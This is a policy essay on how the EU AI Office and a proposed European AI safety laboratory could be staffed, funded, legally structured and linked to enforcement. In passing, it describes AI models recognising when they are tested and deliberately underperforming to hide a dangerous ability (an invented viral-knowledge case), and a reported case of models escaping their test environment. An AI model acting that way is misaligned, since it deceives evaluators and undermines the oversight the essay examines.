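In February 2024 the Commission planned to recruit 80 people from outside for the AI Office and transfer 20 from its own departments. It told member states that the EU's budget up to 2027 had no extra money for this, Euronews reported. By May the Commission planned for the Office to have more than 140 staff when it began work in June, according to the Law Society of Ireland.

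The European AI Office took about two years to grow to more than 140 staff. It had more than 100 a year after its launch, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and more than 125 by autumn 2025. In 2026, before enforcement began, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140. Over 40 of them were in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

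Other reports give the safety unit fewer people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36 in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported around the same time that the safety and compliance units had 71 people together, which is consistent with 36 in one and 35 in the other. In late September the *New York Times*, as summarised by Uuk, put the safety unit at about 40.

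These figures could all be right. A few people may have left before July and others may have joined by September. The higher counts may also include trainees or officials on loan from national governments.

The European Commission hopes to add about 40 contract staff during 2027, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people, probably in the same posts. The safety and compliance units will share the posts, which are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as scientists. The Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short.

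The two units will have about 111 people if every post is filled and nobody leaves. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who later criticised the Commission's enforcement, wanted at least 200 in the two units. Virkkunen had promised 200 for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to an opinion piece in the European Business Review.

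### Why hiring is slow

A machine-learning researcher who saw the Commission's call in July 2026 had to register in the database of EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, and fill in a separate form by 8 September. The Commission searches the forms whenever a post becomes vacant. If she is among the best matches, it may invite her to a multiple-choice test and an interview, but neither guarantees an offer. As the posts are spread over 2027, she could wait more than a year, and an AI company could make her several offers in that time.

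A researcher's first contract at the AI Office would last one year, and the Commission could extend it to six years at most. If she spent five years studying why models hide their abilities, she would have to leave soon after finishing, when her knowledge would be most useful to the Office.

A colleague of hers from Toronto couldn't apply without EU citizenship. Applicants also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. These rules shrink a pool that Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface described to Transformer as already "very small".

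The effect of national balance is harder to measure. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that there was a fixed rule and thought national balance was more of an unspoken political wish. But the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice for the AI Office, refers to a list of underrepresented member states, so nationality seems to play some formal part in at least some of the hiring.

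### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It now has over 100 technical staff, according to its website. The institute has at least twice as many technical specialists as the AI Office's safety unit, which is the fairest comparison because much of the rest of the Office works on promoting AI or on other parts of the AI Act.

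Britain also pays more, but EU staff pay very little tax, which narrows the difference. In autumn 2025 the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. The top package in a British advert, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, is £145,000, or about $196,000 at the time. British income tax and national insurance would reduce that to about £89,000, roughly the top AI Office salary before EU tax. The leading AI companies pay far more than either employer.

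Britain's lead is therefore probably due less to pay than to its freedom to hire quickly and from abroad. AISI sponsors visas for technical staff, but it still has to vet people for sensitive work. The usual security clearance requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A European laboratory that recruited worldwide would have similar trouble if its staff had to handle companies' secrets.

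The British institute has also had more money. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

### New scientists or the regulator's scientists

CFG, the think tank behind the blueprint, thinks a big enough project could attract people the Commission can't. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki, would start by hiring a few famous scientists. It points to Geoffrey Irving in Britain and Paul Christiano in the United States, whose presence helped their countries' institutes recruit others. *CERN for AI*, CFG's longer 2024 proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, adds that researchers go where the computing power is. It cites figures showing that only 71% of AI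 researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, while more than 13% leave for the United States.

If the laboratory persuaded some of those people to come back, Europe would have more experts, and a few might later move to the AI Office. The Office would also lose nothing if the laboratory hired people who would never have worked for a regulator.

But a new laboratory could most easily hire specialists who already live in Europe and know how to test models, and the AI Office employs some of them. The Office has already lost staff to the British institute, and CFG's laboratory would be a much stronger competitor. Juijn and colleagues allow an average of €500,000 a year for each of its 3,000 staff, while the AI Office's top advertised salary was worth about €100,000. The €500,000 presumably includes costs besides salary, but the laboratory could still offer far more.

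The laboratory would also need the kind of evaluators that the AI Office is struggling to find. Juijn and colleagues propose that it include a unit to assess risks from frontier models and receive reports of incidents. The unit would build up expertise like the British institute's and stay independent of regulators, so that companies would have less reason to withhold reports.

The timing makes this worse, because a new laboratory would do most of its hiring in its first few years, while researchers returning from abroad would take time to arrive and longer to reach the regulator. If the laboratory opened soon, the AI Office could lose scientists during its first major cases. Joint appointments would help, such as three years at the laboratory and one at the Office. A smaller laboratory that paid about as much as the Office would also help.

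### Special pay inside the AI Office

The top pay package at Britain's AI Security Institute consists of a civil service salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The institute is part of a ministry, according to its website. Governments can therefore pay scarce specialists more without creating a separate institution.

The same allowance would be about €87,000 a year in Brussels. Paying it to 40 people would cost €3.5 million a year, and to 100 people €8.7 million. The Parliament and the member states would probably have to change the EU's staff rules first. The Commission's lawyers might also resent earning half as much as the scientists they work with, and other departments would soon ask for the same allowance for their own specialists.

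Higher pay wouldn't speed up hiring or let the researcher from Toronto apply. Since tax removes much of Britain's pay advantage, the AI Office might gain more from making offers within a few weeks, opening research jobs to non-Europeans and extending contracts beyond six years. Those changes and an allowance would remove most of the staffing case for a new institution. They wouldn't attract researchers who dislike casework unless the Office also protected some of its scientists from it.

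I therefore expect special terms to be the better first step, because they are cheap and would help the regulator even if Europe later built a laboratory.

### What the €30–35 billion would buy

Juijn and colleagues break down CFG's central estimate of €31.5 billion over three years. The largest item is €13 billion for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", at €65,000 each. Connecting them would cost €5 billion, and the buildings, cooling and other infrastructure €6.5 billion. Energy would add €1.5 billion, although the stated assumptions about power use and prices give only about €0.9 billion. Staff would cost €4.5 billion and other operations €1 billion.

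An institute that only tested and studied models would need much less. Suppose it had 250 staff, like Britain's, at an average cost of €200,000 a year, and 1,000 superchips at CFG's prices, including their share of the buildings and energy. Allow another €50 million for trials with volunteers, secure rooms and access to commercial models. These numbers are invented, but they give a sense of scale:

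| Cost over three years | CFG's laboratory | Testing and research institute |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, including buildings and energy | €26 billion | €130 million |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | €150 million |
| Other costs | €1 billion | €50 million |
| Total | €31.5 billion | €330 million |

CFG's laboratory would cost about 95 times as much as the smaller institute, and computing accounts for 83% of the difference. Even if the institute's budget doubled, the laboratory would still cost nearly 50 times as much.

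The two would also need different kinds of funding. Juijn and colleagues call it unrealistic to find €30–35 billion by moving money within the EU budget. They suggest joint borrowing, or pooling money from the Commission, member states and companies. Borrowing would require a laboratory "designed to pay for itself", which helps explain why the blueprint includes products and licences. The smaller institute would cost €110 million a year, less than 1% of average annual spending under Horizon Europe, and could operate without customers.

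The institute should also avoid gifts from companies whose models it tests. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That may be a good bargain for a laboratory that uses AI to detect diseases, but one that judges the models should pay for its own access.

Juijn and colleagues argue that spending too little is the riskier choice, because a second-rate model may attract hardly any users. This is a good argument about products, but safety research doesn't have to compete for users. A better way of detecting a model's hidden abilities is useful even if a small institute invents it.

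### How the estimate has aged

CFG chose 200,000 superchips to make the laboratory competitive with the leading companies by 2026. A laboratory founded now would have to aim for about 2029. Companies rarely publish what their newest models cost to train, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Three more years at that rate would raise the computing bill from €26 billion to roughly €360 billion.

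CFG's laboratory would also be small compared with the data centres that leading companies have planned. It would have 470 megawatts of computing equipment, whereas in 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning a 5,000-megawatt site, to open between 2028 and 2030. At CFG's prices, a site that size would cost about €260 billion. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a four-year, $500 billion data-centre programme. Much of that capacity will serve customers, so these figures overstate the cost of training alone. Still, €30–35 billion is probably far too little to build a laboratory that could keep up with the leading companies.

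Meanwhile, matching an older model has become much cheaper. Juijn and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on the equivalent of 2,000 to 5,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. The smaller institute's 1,000 superchips would each contain two of these chips, putting it at the bottom of that range. It could probably train a research model of that size over several months if it used its computers for little else.

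### Research without a frontier model

A laboratory doesn't need its own frontier model to work out whether harmless laboratory tasks are a fair substitute for weapon-making, or how many volunteers a trial needs. It can use existing models for many experiments on people. The British institute's study of what makes AI models persuasive, published in *Science*, is an example.

Researchers who want to study a model's internals can download one with open weights. They can look for signs that it recognises when it is being tested, remove its safeguards, or train it to hide an ability and see whether colleagues can find it. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Juijn and colleagues accept that if open models keep up with the frontier,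 a European laboratory has less reason to build its own from scratch.

Some research would still require training large models. A new design meant to be safe from the start may work in a small model and fail in a much bigger one, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only at the largest scale. Studying the internals of large models also takes a lot of computing power, though far less than training a series of frontier models. The institute could test a design at several smaller sizes and, if the results held up as the models grew, ask a company to try it at full scale.

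Researchers can answer other questions only if a particular company helps them or the law compels it to. To find out why OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, they would need the records of the test, and probably details of how the company trained the models. They may also need access to a closed model's weights to check whether it is deliberately underperforming. To learn how often a company's monitoring misses something, they would need to see its internal logs.

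Building a European frontier model wouldn't provide any of this. With €31.5 billion, the laboratory would know how its own model worked, but it would still have to ask OpenAI for the records unless the Commission used its powers to get them.

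## Legal forms, and how a finding would reach the enforcer

The Commission could use its powers to obtain the records a separate laboratory needs, but only if the law links the two bodies. The laboratory's legal form affects how close that link can be, who pays for the laboratory, who appoints its director and how soon it could open.

### Four legal forms

Europe could keep the scientists in the Commission and give their unit special protection, or move them to an EU agency like the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). It could also create a Joint Undertaking, a research partnership with its own legal identity, under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Or governments could sign a new treaty, as CERN's founders did.

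| | Protected Commission unit | EU agency | Joint Undertaking | Treaty organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the budget | The Commission, within the EU budget | Its board, mostly with EU money | Its board, with EU research money and members' contributions | Its council, with members' contributions |
| Who appoints the director | The Commission | Its board, usually from the Commission's shortlist | Its board, usually from the Commission's shortlist | Its council |
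| Staff rules | The EU's | The EU's | Usually the EU's | Its own |
| Who can join | Nobody outside the EU | EU countries, and others by agreement | The EU, willing countries inside and outside it, and often companies | Any country the founders accept |
| Time to create | Months, or longer if it needs a law | About two to four years | About one to three years | About five years |

The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, is a good model for a protected unit. It belongs to the Commission, but EU law forbids its head to take instructions from any government or institution about an investigation. The head serves a single seven-year term and can take the Commission to court for threatening the office's independence. Scientists with that protection would be much harder to pressure than scientists protected only by an internal Commission decision, but the Parliament and the member states would have to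 pass a law to create it.

An agency would be more separate from the Commission, but its scientists would normally come under the same staff rules that slow the AI Office's hiring. It would also take time to set up. The Commission proposed the Anti-Money Laundering Authority in July 2021, and it began work four years later.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) recommends a Joint Undertaking for its own laboratory. It commissioned The Good Lobby, a nonprofit, to compare six existing organisations, and judged them against seven requirements. Four requirements concern products or private money, which a safety institute doesn't need. The other three are flexible hiring, full membership for countries outside the EU, and speed.

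CFG cites EuroHPC, which buys Europe's supercomputers, as evidence that a Joint Undertaking can be set up quickly. EuroHPC became operational ten months after the Commission proposed it, but the Commission ran it until September 2020, more than two and a half years after the proposal. EuroHPC has also struggled to hire, and CFG cites the EU's auditors, who found that it recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed a lack of administrators and the shortage of specialists. CFG thinks a new Joint Undertaking could avoid some of this trouble by not adopting EuroHPC's restrictive terms of employment.

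A Joint Undertaking has two other drawbacks for a safety institute. Article 187 provides for Joint Undertakings to carry out EU research programmes, so the form would suit a research centre better than a body that routinely tests products for enforcement cases. The Commission also often has half the votes on the board, so the scientists would be closer to the regulator than the body's separate legal identity suggests.

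A treaty organisation would be the most independent of the Commission and the freest to hire. According to CFG, CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding, which protects long projects better than an annual budget does. Countries can also join CERN as associate members or observers. But treaties are slow. In 2015, governments began negotiating a treaty for the Square Kilometre Array Observatory, which is building two giant radio telescopes. The treaty came into force in January 2021.

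### The Meroni doctrine

In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to even out the price of scrap metal. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, challenged its bill. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority had delegated too much of its responsibility.

Under the Meroni doctrine, an EU institution can delegate to another body "clearly defined executive powers" whose use a court can check against objective criteria. It can't delegate wide discretion to choose between competing public aims, because the treaties gave that responsibility to the institution, and companies and citizens would lose some of their protection if it passed to another body.

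An agency that advises avoids this problem because the Commission still makes the decision. An AI agency could freely report that a model helps novices make weapons. If it could also withdraw the model from the market, it would have to weigh that danger against the model's benefits to millions of users, which is the kind of discretion the doctrine restricts.

The doctrine allows agencies to make some decisions. In 2014 the Court upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to impose emergency bans on short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. The law allowed a ban only under specific conditions, such as a threat to financial stability that national authorities hadn't dealt with, and any ban had to be temporary. An AI agency could probably have a similarly narrow power, for example to demand a fixed list of documents about any model trained with more than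 a set amount of computation. It would be much harder to write objective criteria for when a model is too dangerous to sell, because the science is unsettled.

The doctrine also limits how much weight the law can give to a laboratory's findings. If the Commission had to withdraw every model the laboratory called dangerous, the laboratory would in effect be making the decision, so the Commission has to remain free to disagree.

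### Alerts and outside evaluators

The AI Act already contains some of the links a separate laboratory would need. Article 90 lets the Act's scientific panel send the AI Office a qualified alert about a dangerous model. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include information the panel has gathered on its own initiative. A laboratory could therefore take a finding to the panel. However, the Commission "may" investigate after an alert but is not required to, and Article 90 sets no deadline for an answer.

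Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for compliance with the Act if the information it has demanded from the company isn't enough. The Office can also evaluate a model for systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the final rules on how the Commission appoints outside experts for this work, and keeps the access powers from the March draft.

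The Commission must normally choose experts through an open call, but it can keep a standing list and appoint people from it without another competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire evaluators under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. The AI Office already looks for outside help through procurement, and the Commission has mentioned a call for tenders on AI safety that includes testing the safety and security of AI agents.

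The final rules are stricter about independence than the draft. Each expert must now declare their interests, as Uuk had recommended. The Commission must consider an expert's recent contracts with AI companies and whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. Both could be a problem for a permanent laboratory, which would need contracts with companies for access to their models and might work for the Commission every year. But the Commission only has to take these ties into account, so they wouldn't automatically disqualify the laboratory.

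A company can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert. The Commission can dismiss the expert if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. It can also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to protect confidential information.

Companies also hire external evaluators to help meet their duties under Article 55. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring these evaluators' qualifications and their independence from the company. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026. A public laboratory could presumably score well, but a company could still choose another evaluator.

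### An invented case

Suppose a tester gives a model already on sale 200 exam-style questions about handling dangerous viruses, and it answers 70 correctly. The tester then hides 200 equally difficult questions in what look like emails between laboratory staff, and the model answers 140 correctly. The gap is 35 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 26 to 44), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

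The company had told the Commission that the model scored 35% and didn't need extra safeguards. The model may be recognising tests and deliberately doing badly, which would mean it is hiding a dangerous ability. But the emails may also have contained accidental hints. The model's weights and training records could help settle the question.

**A single body.** If the tester works for the AI Office, the case lawyers could learn of a finding the same day. The panel and the public might not learn of it for months, because the final rules don't require the Commission to publish the results of its evaluations.

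The Commission can demand a company's test results under Article 91. After consulting the AI Board, it can use Article 92 to get the model's weights, and its testers can look inside the model for signs that it recognises when it is being tested. If the company stalls, the Commission can fine it. Uuk pointed out that the Act and the draft rules also mention periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply, but don't specify the grounds or the maximum amount. The final rules don't either. Commission officials have a legal duty to keep the company's secrets within the Commission, even after they leave.

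The Commission decides what to do. It can order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it has preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act. A hidden ability isn't a breach in itself, so the Commission would have to argue that the company had failed in its duty under Article 55 to evaluate the model properly and reduce its systemic risks.

If the Commission moves towards a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus evidence. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file, but not the Commission's internal documents, which might include an early memo by one of its scientists blaming the gap on hints in the emails. The company could then argue in court that the people who brought the case had also produced the evidence and withheld their doubts about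 it. The judges can set a different fine, but when reviewing an order to change or withdraw the model, they would mostly check the facts and the reasoning and leave the Commission some room for scientific judgement.

In a **linked pair**, the tester works at a separate laboratory that has a legal duty to report serious dangers to the AI Office. The Office might hear about a danger within a few days. If the laboratory must also tell the scientific panel, the Office can't quietly ignore the report.

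The laboratory can't demand the weights itself. But if its scientists are on the Commission's standing list, the Commission can appoint them quickly and use Article 92 to get them access. They must then protect the company's secrets and use secure systems. The company may object to the scientists, and its objection would be stronger if the laboratory had accepted free computing credits from a competitor.

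The Commission can easily pass information to the experts it appoints. It is harder for the laboratory to pass information to the Commission if the laboratory first got the model through a voluntary agreement. A promise of confidentiality might stop the laboratory from telling the Office about the gap, unless the law clearly put the duty to report above the contract.

The Commission would still make the decision, as the Meroni doctrine requires. In court, it could rely on a report by scientists who had no stake in winning the case. The company's experts could probably see the report and the method behind it, and perhaps the earlier drafts. The final rules keep internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel out of the file, but they don't mention those of appointed experts. The company would therefore be more likely to learn of any doubts the laboratory had about the emails.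 This might lose the Commission the case, but it would be fairer to the company.

A fully independent laboratory, set up by treaty and with no duties towards the Commission, could decide for itself whom to tell about a finding. If it told only the company, the company might fix the problem, or it might train the model to do equally badly on the questions in the emails. If it published everything, it would show criminals how to get the model's help. It could publish the size of the gap and keep the questions secret, but the Commission couldn't check the result from that alone.

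If the laboratory asked the company for the weights, the company could refuse. The Commission could get them under Article 92, but it couldn't simply pass them on. The Act lets it share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under confidentiality arrangements, but a research laboratory with British and Canadian members isn't a regulator.

The laboratory's findings would also be hard to use as evidence in court. International organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits, and their archives are legally protected, so a judge might be unable to make the laboratory hand over the original test questions and answers if the company wanted them. The Commission would probably have to treat the laboratory's report as a tip and repeat the test with its own staff or appointed experts.

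Full independence would help most if the Commission preferred to ignore a finding, for example to avoid a trade dispute with the United States. The Commission might leave its own scientists' finding unpublished, but it would find it much harder to ignore a laboratory that could publish without its permission.

### The links a separate laboratory would need

The independent laboratory in this example could discover the danger but could not fully investigate it or bring it to court. Five links would solve most of that problem.

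Under a **duty to report**, the laboratory would have to tell both the AI Office and the scientific panel within a few days of having good reason to suspect a serious danger. No contract with a company could prevent this. The report would name the model and summarise the danger and the evidence, but it wouldn't need to include the company's trade secrets. Companies might share less with the laboratory, but a high threshold for reporting would limit this, because they could still discuss ordinary weaknesses in confidence.

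A **duty to respond** would make the Commission answer the laboratory by a deadline, perhaps ten working days, or two in an emergency. It could open a case, ask for more evidence or explain why it disagreed. EU courts already expect something similar when an EU institution departs from expert advice. In a 2002 case about an antibiotic in animal feed, the EU's lower court ruled that an institution could reject a scientific committee's opinion if it gave specific reasons of comparable scientific quality. That standard would leave the decision with the Commission, as the Meroni doctrine requires, without letting it ignore the laboratory.

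**Access by law** matters most for research that isn't part of an enforcement case. Article 92 gives appointed experts access to evaluate a particular model, but a scientist studying why models can detect that they are being tested may need access to ten models for several years. The EU could amend the AI Act to require companies to give a named public laboratory this access, under security conditions set in advance. The Commission could enforce this requirement, so the laboratory still wouldn't fine anyone.

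Shared secrecy rules would let the Office and the laboratory exchange files without negotiating each time. The laboratory would also have to keep companies' secrets from its own member governments, some of which want to help their national AI industry. A treaty organisation would need an explicit agreement with the EU on confidentiality.

For its findings to be usable as evidence, the laboratory would have to record its methods before each test, keep the original data, let the company's outside experts examine both, and send its scientists to answer questions in court. A treaty organisation would have to waive its immunity for this purpose.

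Europe could try much of this before creating a new institution. The Commission could put an existing university laboratory on its standing list, promise to answer the laboratory's reports within a fixed time, and appoint the laboratory's scientists when a case needed them. The panel's alerts could serve as a second channel. Only standing research access and a duty to report that overrides private contracts clearly need new legislation. These links would be easier to set up with an agency or a Joint Undertaking than with a treaty organisation, because the EU could write them into the body's founding law.

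### Three recommendations from 2026

A group of experts convened by the economist Monika Schnitzer wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). Besides economic strength, the strategy covers how to protect Europeans from shocks caused by AI and build robust public institutions. It concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, because a successful European one would be extremely expensive. The group let industry experts comment on drafts but gave them no vote or veto. According to Uuk, one of the strategy's authors presented it to the AI Board in November.

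Under the strategy, an alliance of willing member states would use Europe's strong positions in the AI supply chain, such as the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*. The strategy also includes a target of raising Europe's share of the world's AI data-centre capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030. The alliance could bargain for access to models for testers as well as customers. It could also be the core of a Joint Undertaking or a treaty organisation, since neither needs all 27 EU countries as members.

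The November statement by the European Group on Ethics and the Commission's chief scientific advisers is more directly about oversight. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) lists the statement's four recommendations: keep the rules strong, match the pace of AI development to the danger, build an independent capacity to evaluate models, and build a system for safety and continuous learning. The abstract, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, calls for more scientific expertise and evaluation infrastructure, incident reporting, and learning from near misses, but doesn't name a new institution to do this.

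*Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes the debate over AI risks as increasingly divisive, with some people fearing catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks or systems that pursue their own goals. This division would probably slow negotiations to set up a treaty organisation.
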